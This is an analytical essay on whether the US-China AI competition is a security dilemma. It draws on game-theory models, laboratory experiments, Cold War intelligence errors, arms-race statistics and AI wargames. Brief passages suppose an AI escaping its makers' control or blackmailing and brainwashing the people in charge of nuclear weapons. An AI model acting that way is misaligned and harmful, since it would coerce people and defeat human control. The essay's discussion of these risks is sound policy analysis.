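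Governments have sometimes asked a rival about its intentions directly. The United States asked Stalin what he wanted shortly after the Second World War, and the British often discussed asking Hitler. Overhearing a rival's private discussions would be better, but a rival who knew about the listening could stage them. People who judge a rival correctly have not necessarily used a better method. Robert Vansittart, the most senior official in the British Foreign Office, recognised soon after Hitler took power that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the status quo. Jervis found no clear sign that Vansittart had reasoned better, or had more evidence, than the colleagues who disagreed.

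In a passage that the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki quotes, Jervis advises people debating policy to ask what behaviour by the adversary would bear on their view. An official who reads both a Chinese build-up and a Chinese pause as signs of aggression is not using evidence. Since some uncertainty will remain, Jervis wants policies that do not fail disastrously if their guess about the adversary is wrong. Such policies have to combine a credible willingness to fight with credible promises, and he admits that nobody has fully worked out how to do this.

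### How a few aggressors can make everyone arm

A spiral can start even if nobody makes any of these psychological errors. The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström show this with a game in which two actors decide simultaneously whether to arm. Each knows its own cost of arming, *c*, but not the other's. The cost might be low because weapons are cheap or because the leader enjoys having them.

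Suppose that *c* can be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Arming alone brings a gain of 0.05, and an unarmed actor loses *d* if its rival arms. One actor's payoffs are then:

| | Rival arms | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −*c* | 0.05 − *c* |
| Hold back | −*d* | 0 |

If the rival arms with probability *p*, an actor does better by arming whenever its cost *c* is below 0.05(1 − *p*) + *dp*. About 5% of actors, the aggressors, have a cost below 0.05 and arm whatever they expect the rival to do. All other actors would prefer that nobody armed.

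Now suppose *d* is 1. An actor that knows at least 5% of possible rivals will arm should arm if its cost is below 0.05 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.05, or 0.0975, so 9.75% will arm. Everyone can work this out, and a 9.75% chance of an armed rival is enough to frighten actors with costs up to about 0.143 into arming too. The table shows the share that arms after each round of reasoning.

| Round | *d* = 1 | *d* = 0.5 |
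|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 7.25% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| 14 | 51% | 9.1% |
| 45 | 90% | 9.1% |

The actors reason through these rounds before anyone moves. When *d* is 1, the first 5% frighten another 4.75%, who frighten another 4.5%, and so on until the total reaches 100%. When *d* is 0.5, each new group is less than half the size of the one before, so the total stops at 1 in 11.

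Making aggressors rarer would not help when *d* is 1. If only one actor in a thousand were an aggressor, the fear would spread more slowly but would still reach everyone. The outcome depends on how the costs of arming are distributed. Baliga and Sjöström prove that everyone arms, however rare aggressors are, if for every cost *c*, *d* times the share of actors with a cost below *c* is at least *c*. If very few actors have a low cost of arming, this condition fails and the fear can stop spreading.

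Their proof assumes that an actor facing an armed rival is always worse off unarmed than armed. With *d* at 0.5, this is false for half the actors, who would not arm even if they were certain that the rival would. In later work, Baliga and Sjöström allow for such "dominant strategy doves", who matter here because fear cannot make them arm. If an AI rival could win a decisive strategic advantage, *d* would be very large and there would be few doves of this kind. Protection against whatever a rival builds would lower *d*.

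The spiral also requires both sides to be in doubt. If everyone knew one actor's cost, and it was above 0.0975, as it is for about nine actors in ten, then even with *d* at 1 there would be a stable outcome in which that actor and any rival except an aggressor held back. A government that could prove its reluctance to race might therefore prevent a race without learning anything about its rival.

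### Whether talking helps

Baliga and Sjöström found that actors in this game can learn something from talks, even though all of them, including those who plan to arm, want their rival to hold back and so have a reason to claim to be peaceful. Talks can work because some actors have more to gain from coordinating with the rival than from soothing it.

In their solution, the actors most reluctant to arm truthfully call themselves doves. The most eager, including all the aggressors, falsely say the same because they want to find the rival unarmed. Actors in between call themselves hawks. They would match whatever the rival did, and they most want to avoid guessing wrong. If both actors say they are hawks, both hold back, since an aggressor would have claimed to be a dove. If one says hawk and the other says dove, both arm. If both say they are doves, each takes a chance on the other, and a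 sincere dove sometimes meets a liar.

If aggressors are rare enough, almost everyone is a sincere dove, and the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to nearly zero. But they must be very rare. With 5% aggressors and *d* at 1.2, solving the paper's equations gives mutual restraint in about 43% of encounters, an arms race in 30%, and an armed actor facing an unarmed one in 27%. With 1%, mutual restraint rises only to about 63%. Most of the liars are doves who arm because they fear that the other dove is lying too.

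Baliga and Sjöström show that talks of this kind cannot remove the risk of exploitation, because any solution that sometimes avoids an arms race must sometimes let an aggressor arm alone. They assume that misplaced fear is the problem, so their result cannot show whether it is. If moving first brings a large advantage, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and talking is useless.

### Learning from restraint

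Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), which Baliga and Sjöström summarise, describes a kind of mistrust that spreads less easily. Kydd's states are either greedy or security-seeking. If greedy states are rare enough, security-seekers have no reason to arm, because there are no nearly greedy states through which fear could spread. The game also lasts several periods, so each state can learn about its rival from the rival's first moves.

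Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance its rival is an aggressor. It expects an aggressor to arm 90% of the time and a security-seeker to arm out of fear 40% of the time. If the rival arms, the chance that it is an aggressor rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.32), or 36%. If it holds back, the chance falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.48), or 4%. In the earlier example, 36% was just enough to make racing better than preparing, and at 4% simple restraint was better than racing.

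Rational suspicion can therefore spiral, since two frightened states that both arm will grow more afraid of each other. But it grows gradually, and restraint reduces it. A government that treats arming as proof of hostility raises its estimate that the rival is an aggressor from 20% straight to 100%. One that dismisses restraint as a trick stays at 20% however much restraint the rival shows. Restraint is sometimes a trick, and if aggressors learned to hold back as often as security-seekers, it would reveal nothing about a rival's intentions. It is therefore informative only if an aggressor would lose a lot by imitating it.

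Kydd's version seems closer to the present competition, because the United States and China observe each other's models, chips and data centres month by month. Baliga and Sjöström's model, with its single irreversible choice, would fit better if one side were about to gain an advantage that the other could never undo.

### Whether people see the rival's fear

Experiments give some idea of how well people avoid the errors Jervis described. For *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Kertzer, Brutger and Quek ran parallel survey experiments on the public in China and the United States. People in both countries thought as the security dilemma predicts, especially the Chinese respondents. The researchers also tested the usual remedy, asking people to consider the other side's point of view. This changed which policies people preferred, but often towards escalation. According to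 the summary on HKU's *Faculty members* page, perspective-taking can backfire when people see a threat to their identity or goals. For example, someone who imagines Beijing's view of Taiwan may become more worried about China and less about a misunderstanding.

Other results are more encouraging. *Patriotism or Pressure?*, a 2025 preprint that reuses survey and experimental data from the two countries, finds that taking the other side's perspective reduces support for escalation, though little of the effect comes from changing how people see the security dilemma. *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* reports that perspective-taking raises support for international agreements, but that party loyalty undercuts the effect. Abbe (2026) cautions that American officials who imagine themselves in China's position may assume that Chinese leaders think like Americans.

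*How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (Bell and Quek, 2025) surveyed Americans and Chinese in early 2020 and mid-2023. It prompted respondents to think about reasons for calm: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons, or the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these prompts easily reduced how threatened people felt. This gives some support to Butterfield's pessimism over Herz's hope that understanding the dilemma would soften it, although a survey prompt is a much weaker lesson than years of diplomacy.

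In a 2015 experiment in China that HKU also summarises, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston tested ways for Chinese leaders to justify backing down in a territorial dispute. Concessions were more popular when leaders cited the cost to China's development or accepted United Nations mediation, and less popular, especially among nationalists, when leaders backed down in the face of American military threats. An American threat meant to extract a concession could therefore make it harder for a Chinese leader to offer one.

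There is little evidence that officials judge a rival's intentions better than the public does. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens and concluded that political scientists overstate the difference between the two groups. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer find that quick, intuitive thinking favours the deterrence model, while careful thought leans towards diplomacy. Their evidence includes an experiment under time pressure and the language of American officials during the Cold War. *The Damocles Delusion* links intuitive thinking to a sense of power. People who feel powerful perceive more threat, and in American records from the Cold War, a sense of American power goes together with greater fear of the Soviet Union and China. If this holds for AI, the leading country may be more likely to exaggerate the danger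 from its rival.

Group discussion does not reliably correct a first impression either. In experiments by Kertzer and colleagues, groups were as prone to hawkish biases as individuals, and groups with diverse members did about as well as groups with similar members. Another of their experiments tested how people judge an adversary's resolve, which is different from its hostility but just as hard to observe. Groups started with higher estimates than individuals and changed them less in response to new information.

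## Judging whether the technology rewards moving first

Even a government that studies its rival carefully may misjudge what the rival wants. How much harm the mistake does depends largely on the technology. A state can safely wait only if it could survive a surprise attack. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis asked whether a technology favours attack or defence, and whether other states can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other.

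### Two variables and four situations

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully. It depends partly on cost. If a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attack with 50 cents of defence, each reply in an arms race can be smaller than the move that provoked it, and the race dies out. If it needs two dollars of defence instead, the race speeds up. The balance also depends on whether a state with a given set of forces does better by striking first or by absorbing the other side's attack. When missiles are easy for an enemy to destroy on the ground, whoever fires first has an advantage.

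Jervis's other variable is whether defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Forts, for example, can stop an army but can't be used to invade. Russia built its railways to a wider gauge than its neighbours', which made invasion harder in both directions. Where such measures are enough, a state that only wants security can protect itself without frightening others, and an aggressor gives warning when it buys offensive weapons such as heavy mobile guns. But the distinction is often unclear, because defences can also serve offensive aims. Germany's foreign minister said in 1936 that once German forts kept France out, the countries of Central Europe would rethink their policies. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover the battlefield.

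Together the two variables give four situations, each of which leaves a security-seeker with different options.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | It must arm as an aggressor would, and may have to strike first. | It alarms others somewhat, but can keep smaller forces than its rival and react slowly. |
| **Preparations look different** | It can buy defensive forces if it can afford them, and must watch for rivals who buy the other kind. | It can be safe without threatening anyone, and aggressors reveal themselves by what they build. |

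Jervis thought most of history fits the top right-hand cell. Nuclear weapons can produce the same result in a different way. Nobody can defend a city against them, but attacking makes no sense if the victim can still retaliate. Both sides can have that protection at once, and neither needs to match every missile the other builds. Anything that threatens the rival's ability to retaliate therefore counts as offensive, including equipment for finding submarines and, as critics of the Bush missile shield argued, missile defences.

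### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling imagined an armed homeowner meeting an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so for fear that the other is about to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether this could happen even between two rational players, with each one's fear of the other's fear acting as a "multiplier" on a small initial chance of attack.

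Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state loses 20 if it strikes first, 100 if it is struck first, and nothing if there is peace. Striking is better than waiting if the chance of being attacked is above 20%. If the state protects its forces well enough to lose only 40 in a surprise attack, the threshold rises to 50%. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, points out that early writers on the subject neglected what states expect from peace. If this state expects to lose 10 even in peacetime, perhaps because it is falling behind, the threshold drops from 20% to about 11%.

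The standard historical case is the summer of 1914, when the armies of Europe mobilised, calling up their reserves and moving them to the frontiers. Leaders on both sides believed that whoever moved first could break into the other's territory, disrupt its mobilisation and gain an irreversible lead, and they knew that the other side believed this too. The navies felt no such hurry and prepared to defend themselves, because everyone understood that mines, submarines and coastal guns made it hopeless to attack a fleet in port.

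The generals were wrong about the land war, because trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that leaders who had known this would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

It is less certain how much of the war this fear explains. Jervis calls the history "quite ambiguous" and says it has been fiercely disputed. One long argument is over whether Germany started the war deliberately to become a world power or backed Austria only to save a weakening ally. If Germany wanted the war, fear of a surprise attack affected when the war began more than why. Jervis argued in 1978 that the two motives are hard to separate, because leaders who believed that attackers had the advantage saw war as the best way both to expand and to avoid decline. He also conceded that the same powers had come through several earlier crises without fighting.

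### Striking out of fear in the laboratory

Experiments can separate fear from ambition more cleanly than history can. In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) gave each player in a pair 1,500 yen and a button. Pressing the button cost 100 yen, took 1,000 yen from the other player and disabled the other player's button. If neither pressed before time ran out, both kept all their money. Almost half of the players pressed the button. When only one player in each pair had a working button, and so had nothing to fear, one in 26 pressed it, which means spite explains very little of the result.

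Lowering the stakes may help. In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), players had 1,000 yen and could lose 500, and 19.3% of 176 students struck. If two players who both press are equally likely to be faster, pressing has the higher expected payoff when the other's chance of pressing is above 18% in the original game and 33% in this one. But these thresholds do not predict behaviour well. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016), the payoffs put the threshold at 40%, yet about 40% of individuals struck after having five minutes to think. Teams of three struck about twice as often when they faced one person, though not when they faced another team. They may have done so because they had more money at stake in total, or because they wrongly expected a lone opponent to panic.

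*Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) used a game with many rounds, in which players could wipe out an opponent's earnings and end the opponent's ability to strike back. The study found no pure nastiness, but players strongly feared it, and up to 80% of them struck. Mutual trust reduced hostility considerably.

Abbink, Dong and Huang's *Arms Races and Conflict* (2019) added weapons to this game. Players earned money over 12 rounds and could buy one "rocket" per round. A player who struck with more rockets than the opponent destroyed the opponent safely, one who struck with fewer destroyed only themselves, and a strike between equals destroyed both. Striking always cost money and never earned any.

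| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
| Equal start, arsenals visible | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Equal start, arsenals hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| The same head start, but the players also trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |

Hiding the arsenals prevented most attacks but didn't reduce what players spent on rockets. Players who couldn't see their rival's stock couldn't know whether a strike would work. Small leads were more dangerous than large ones. In the version with a head start and no trade, 15 of the 21 strikes came when the players were half a rocket apart, while most of the pairs that stayed at peace had a gap of at least one and a half.

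The players were students risking a few dollars, and the rules gave whoever was ahead a strike that always succeeded and left the victim unable to retaliate. Unless AI could give a government such a strike, the results don't apply to two countries whose best AI models are a few months apart.

### Telling defensive AI from offensive AI

Preparations for an AI-enabled attack are hard to tell apart from defensive or civilian work. The same model can write a company's software, find security flaws for engineers to repair, and find flaws in a rival's networks for hackers to exploit. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are deeply integrated and often do exactly the same thing. Inspectors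 would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets to distinguish them.

Jervis thought that when weapons look alike, the amount a state spends on them is still evidence of its aims. With AI, this evidence is weaker too. The chips in a data centre limit how much computing it can do, but Miles Brundage, an AI policy specialist who contributed to the same collection, doubts that outward signs can show whether the computing is civilian or military. Rendall and colleagues noted that capability is also hard to count. Commercial demand gives even a state that seeks only security a reason to build far more capacity than its defence requires.

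### Whether AI favours attack

The balance between attack and defence is harder to judge, and may differ between kinds of fighting. In his chapter of the collection, James Fearon guesses that AI will help defenders in conventional war, because attackers have to cross ground, and better surveillance and targeting make that more dangerous. He allows for exceptions, such as a Chinese strike on American forces in the Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

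Cyberattack could either discourage or reward moving first. If each side suspects that the other has penetrated its systems, neither can count on a complicated operation going to plan, which is a reason not to start one. Abbink's players held back for a similar reason when they could not see each other's rockets. But if one side could remove intruders from its own networks while crippling the other's communications, it might fight very successfully for a while. Fearon doesn't know whether that is realistic.

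### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

For nuclear-armed states, the most important question is whether retaliation would still work. Fearon argues that AI could end the nuclear stalemate only if it enabled a first strike that disarms the enemy or an almost perfect defence. He expects neither, even from superintelligence.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same moment. Suppose the target has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker would then have only about a 37% chance of destroying them all. At 99.9% each, the chance rises to about 90%, which still leaves roughly a one in ten chance of losing a city. No one can rehearse such an attack on a real opponent, so the attacker would not know which of these figures was right.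 The defender can also lower the attacker's chances with decoys and random movements. A small arsenal is more exposed, since an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each launcher would destroy all ten of ten launchers about nine times in ten.

This arithmetic would not apply to a cyberattack that disabled every launcher at once through the command system. Fearon proposes isolating that system more rigorously from outside networks and protecting the necessary radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. He adds that the effect of attacking communications alone would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

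A perfect defence seems even harder to Fearon. Missiles can change course unpredictably or travel among decoys, and bombs do not have to arrive by missile. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. A desperate state might smuggle bombs into its rival's cities in advance. Fearon acknowledges that countermeasures could create new dangers, and smuggling bombs plainly would.

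One objection to Fearon's case is that if AI went from ordinary to overwhelming in a few weeks, a defender might not have time to change its forces. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND include the sudden appearance of "decisive wonder weapons" among the security problems that AGI could pose. Fearon replies that ideas need factories, training and thousands of small decisions before they become military power, so the attacker would be slow too. That is a good answer for drones or missile defences but a weaker one for cyberattacks, which need little manufacturing.

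Another objection is that nobody knows the limits of superintelligence. Fearon relies partly on work by Edward Geist, also of RAND, who argues that combining data from many sensors to locate every weapon is a problem no computer could solve. But a problem that can't be solved in general may still be solved well enough in a particular case. Fearon also admits that he has no countermeasure to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons, though he thinks nuclear deterrence would then be among the lesser worries.

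Even if he is right about the technology, leaders may not believe him. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AI to do. Brundage warns that a state which thinks its rival is close to neutralising its deterrent may feel it has to strike first. The generals of 1914 went to war acting on a false belief about the offensive.

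Fearon has the stronger case when states have time to adapt. His critics are most persuasive about the period just after a sudden jump in capability, especially for a country with a small or poorly protected arsenal.

### Where AI competition falls

For now, competition between the United States and China most resembles the situation in which preparations look alike but defence has the advantage, because the threat of nuclear retaliation protects each country much as a strong defence would. Each government has reason to be alarmed by the other's progress and is unlikely to learn its purpose by looking at its data centres. But neither should expect that falling a few months behind would expose it to conquest, so each has time to respond to what the other does. Nuclear deterrence does not settle whether an early lead in AI could bring lasting economic or political dominance.

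The judgement would change if AI began to threaten states' ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. For example, a navy might find that AI could track most of its own missile submarines at sea, or testers might break into a nuclear command system that its operators had thought isolated. Missile defences that coped with large, realistic attacks including decoys would also support changing it, as would jumps in capability that came faster than armed forces could adapt. Any of these would move the competition towards the most dangerous situation, where a state seeking security may have to behave like an aggressor. A dependable way of marking military AI as different from civilian AI, which Vaynman and Volpe propose, would move the competition towards the safest situation.

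Governments should also watch for signs of what a rival believes. If China or the United States put its nuclear forces on higher alert, or let lower-ranking officers launch them, it might fear losing its deterrent. That fear, even if mistaken, would increase the danger of a first strike.

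## Checking the assumption against past rivalries and simulated crises

A mistaken belief about a rival can start a war, so it helps to know how often governments have overestimated or underestimated the threat from their rivals. The Cold War is the best case to study because American analysts recorded their beliefs, and historians can now compare many of them with what the Soviet Union was doing.

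### The missile gap and Team B

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile. American intelligence agencies estimated in 1958 that it could have 100 of them in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added to the alarm by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. After American spy satellites began photographing Soviet territory, the agencies put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers in September 1961, when the true number was about four.

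The figure of 500 was an estimate of what Soviet industry could produce. Nobody had good evidence of what Khrushchev had ordered, so officials planned against what he could have ordered. The Air Force, which stood to receive most of the new American missiles, usually gave the highest figures, and the Army and Navy gave the lowest.

The United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who oversaw the build-up, admitted in a 1967 speech that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union really had been behind, but by the time of the speech it was building so fast that it had more land-based missiles than the United States by about 1970. Within little more than a decade, the U.S. government had greatly overestimated Soviet missile numbers and then greatly underestimated them. The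 strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974 that most of the Pentagon's forecasts of those numbers during the 1960s had been too low.

Wohlstetter's criticism helped bring about the Team B exercise. In 1976 CIA director George H. W. Bush let panels of outside experts reassess the agency's evidence on Soviet nuclear forces. The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the Soviet Union wanted superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It accused CIA analysts of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, which is a real danger in this kind of work. But some of the panel's estimates were far too high. It thought the Soviet Union might build 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the actual number was about 235.

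The panel made a logical error about submarines, which was worse than a bad forecast. It found no evidence that the Soviet Union could detect American submarines without listening for them, and suggested that the Soviet Union might therefore have already deployed such a system in secret. Finding nothing should have made the panel less worried. Suppose analysts give such a system a 10% chance of existing and think a search would find it 60% of the time if it did. After a search that finds nothing, the chance is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.90), or about 4%. If the system would be very hard to find, the chance falls only slightly, but it can't rise.

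Pipes continued to defend the panel's main conclusion, and Soviet generals did plan to fight a nuclear war if one came. But those plans do not show that Soviet leaders wanted to start one. In the years after Team B's report, the CIA's own analysts also tended to give high estimates of the Soviet threat. In 1989 the agency reviewed its forecasts from 1974 to 1986 and found that nearly all had overestimated how fast Soviet nuclear forces would modernise.

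### A secret programme under a treaty

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest case for suspicion. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons but does not provide for inspections. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines but secretly turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

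In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The American government suspected the plant, but some respected scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, thought the Soviet explanation plausible. Meselson's team later showed that the victims had lived or worked downwind of the plant. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

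Anyone who had assumed the worst about Soviet compliance would have been right, but Soviet scientists wrongly assumed the worst about the United States. President Richard Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues thought this was a trick. Alibek changed his mind only when he toured the former American weapons sites in December 1991. His suspicion had helped him justify nearly two decades of work on weapons that the United States had given up.

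Even a correct assumption about the Soviet biological weapons programme would not have settled how the United States should respond. A new American stock of anthrax would not have protected anyone against the Soviet one. Vaccines, better disease surveillance and a demand for inspections might have, and American nuclear weapons already gave Soviet leaders a strong reason not to use their biological weapons. A hidden AI programme could be more dangerous, because a lead in AI might eventually weaken that deterrent. It would also be easy to disguise, because a company has an obvious commercial reason to own a large data centre, whereas Biopreparat needed a cover story for its fermenters.

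It is hard to tell from such cases whether governments overestimate or underestimate their rivals more often. Satellites showed within a few years that the missile gap did not exist, but it took an accident and a defector to expose Biopreparat, and nobody can count the programmes that were never discovered. Known errors therefore probably make underestimates look rarer than they are, which is another reason for caution about Jervis's view that governments mostly err towards suspicion. One error can also lead to the opposite one, as when American agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and then overestimated its weapons in 2003.

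### Able Archer and Operation RYAN

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began Operation RYAN, a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. The KGB told its officers abroad to monitor blood-donation drives, the number of lights on in defence ministries at night, and other such signs. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, reported that his colleagues sent in alarming details because Moscow had asked for them, even though they did not believe them. Moscow then used these reports to justify asking for more.

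The KGB also used a computer program that compared Soviet power with American power, which it set at 100. Its analysts considered a Soviet score of 60 or more safe, but by 1984 the score was 45.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which commanders rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. New American missiles that could reach Soviet territory in minutes were about to arrive in West Germany. Soviet forces raised their alert levels and suspended flights during the exercise, according to The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*. General Leonard Perroots, who ran intelligence for the American air force in Europe, noticed unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert in response. Both sides stood down when the exercise ended.

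In 1984 the CIA played down the danger of the 1983 war scare. But in 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, reviewed the secret evidence and concluded that Washington might have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), a research group that spent 12 years getting the review released, considers the review the best evidence that the scare was real. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) describes the board's view that Soviet leaders had come to believe the United States was seeking superiority so that it could strike first.

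Some historians think the danger was much smaller. Simon Miles, who worked in the archives of former Soviet allies, argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Operation RYAN was still taking shape in 1983 and that Soviet-bloc commanders followed Able Archer knowing it was an exercise. Sergei Akhromeyev, one of the most senior Soviet officers at the time, later told an American journalist that he had not heard of the exercise. The National Security Archive (2013) weakened an older sceptical argument, that the exercise was routine, by publishing official chronologies that show at least four new features, including new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons.

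The evidence that Soviet leaders feared an American first strike at some point in those years is stronger than the evidence that they expected one that week. Commanders can recognize an exercise and still put aircraft on alert in case it is a cover for something else. The longer-lasting fear alone shows how badly each side understood the other. Moscow had built an intelligence operation to look for an attack that Washington was not planning, and many American officials could not believe that anyone was afraid of them. President Ronald Reagan was an exception. After reading the reports, he wrote, in words published by the National Security Archive, that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat", and said he wanted to talk to Soviet leaders face to face.

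The lesson of Perroots's decision is less clear than it seems. The board considered the decision lucky, because he did not know how alarmed the Soviet side might be. If the Soviet Union had been preparing an attack, his decision would have left American aircraft exposed on their runways.

### Whether arms races lead to war

Finding out whether arming in response to a rival usually ends badly requires comparing many crises. In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes involving major powers. He fitted a curve to each country's arms spending, took the growth rate just before the dispute, and multiplied the two countries' rates together. He counted a high product as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

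Wallace's strong result attracted critics, who pointed out that multiplying two countries' growth rates can make a one-sided build-up look like a race. If one country's spending grows by 30% and the other's by 1%, the product is 30, which is higher than the 25 for two countries whose spending each grows by 5%. Wallace also split the world wars into pairs of countries, so a single war between two alliances of three members each could count as nine wars, all following the same build-up.

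Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to replicate Wallace's result using disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970 and a different measure of arms races. Most of the effect disappeared. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tested several measures against several lists of disputes and found a link with every combination, though a much weaker one than Wallace's. The table gives one of her results and a count from more recent data on confrontations between strategic rivals. The count uses a provisional measure of mutual build-ups.

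| | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| More recent data | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

If arms races made no difference, a gap as large as Diehl's would appear by chance about 30% of the time. A gap as large as Sample's would appear about 0.03% of the time, so there is very probably a real association.

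The association does not show that arms races cause wars, because a bitter quarrel can produce both. Suppose there are 100 disputes over something vital, such as territory, and 200 over minor matters. Whether or not the countries have been racing, 30% of the serious disputes and 5% of the minor ones become wars. If countries race before 40 of the serious disputes and 20 of the minor ones, then 13 of the 60 disputes with a race become wars (22%), compared with 27 of the 240 without one (11%). Racing seems to double the risk only because countries race more often before serious disputes.

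Countries may also arm because they already expect a war. Japan and the United States did so before 1941, and if Jervis is right that the two had a real conflict of aims, that conflict would explain both the arming and the fighting. All these studies also begin with disputes that have already broken out, so they would miss cases in which an arms race deterred two countries from starting a dispute at all.

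Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, responded to Sample by asking for research to determine whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. An indirect link might run through domestic politics, for instance, if a build-up strengthened officials who favoured confrontation. The distinction matters to a government deciding whether to race in AI, because holding back might reduce the risk of war if the link is direct or indirect, but not if it is spurious.

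The argument has limits, since about three quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race in Sample's data did not become wars. But none of the four counts supports the old advice to prepare for war if you want peace, because none shows that arming made disputes less likely to escalate.

### AI rivalry in wargames

No past rivalry involved a technology that might escape its makers' control. Wargames let people act out such a rivalry, though the designers' rules affect what happens. The most extensive record comes from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading technology companies. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

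Each game ends around when teams reach "radically transformative AI", which could change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The teams usually formed an American bloc and a Chinese one. In quite a few games, the bloc that was falling behind used cyber operations or military force to keep the leader from finishing. In a few, someone used nuclear weapons. In about a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan to seize its chip factories.

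Agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly were rare. When teams did reach one, the facilitator could ask each of them in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one defected. Defection was harder when teams had put more work into verification. Companies spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was while neglecting it in their own research. The facilitator almost always offered teams the choice to delay deploying their most advanced AI because of safety concerns, but no team ever did.

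A worst-case thinker could cite the defections and a critic of racing could cite the attacks on the leader, but both should allow for how the game works. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it implicitly zero-sum, and its rules include secret actions and victory conditions that reward power. They also designed it so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. A player who deploys unsafe AI on the last turn risks a bad dice roll rather than their own life. The findings also rely on what three facilitators remembered with the help of notes, so they are reported in phrases like "quite a few" instead of counts.

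How rivalry became dangerous is more useful to know than how often it did. Military build-ups seemed less destabilising than cyber build-ups, perhaps because they happened in public. In Intelligence Rising, a team with hidden cyber power could steal the leader's research on the final turn, leaving everyone else almost no time to adjust. In the laboratory game with rockets, however, secrecy was stabilising because it left players unsure whether a strike would work.

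The facilitators became more worried that a race could lead to direct military conflict, and more willing to accept that China might win, provided an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. Such an agreement would address the fear of what a rival would do with a decisive strategic advantage, but it would offer little protection if the winner could break it without consequences.

RAND ran a more realistic exercise with a narrower question. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions in which participants advised an imaginary American president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked the government for help.

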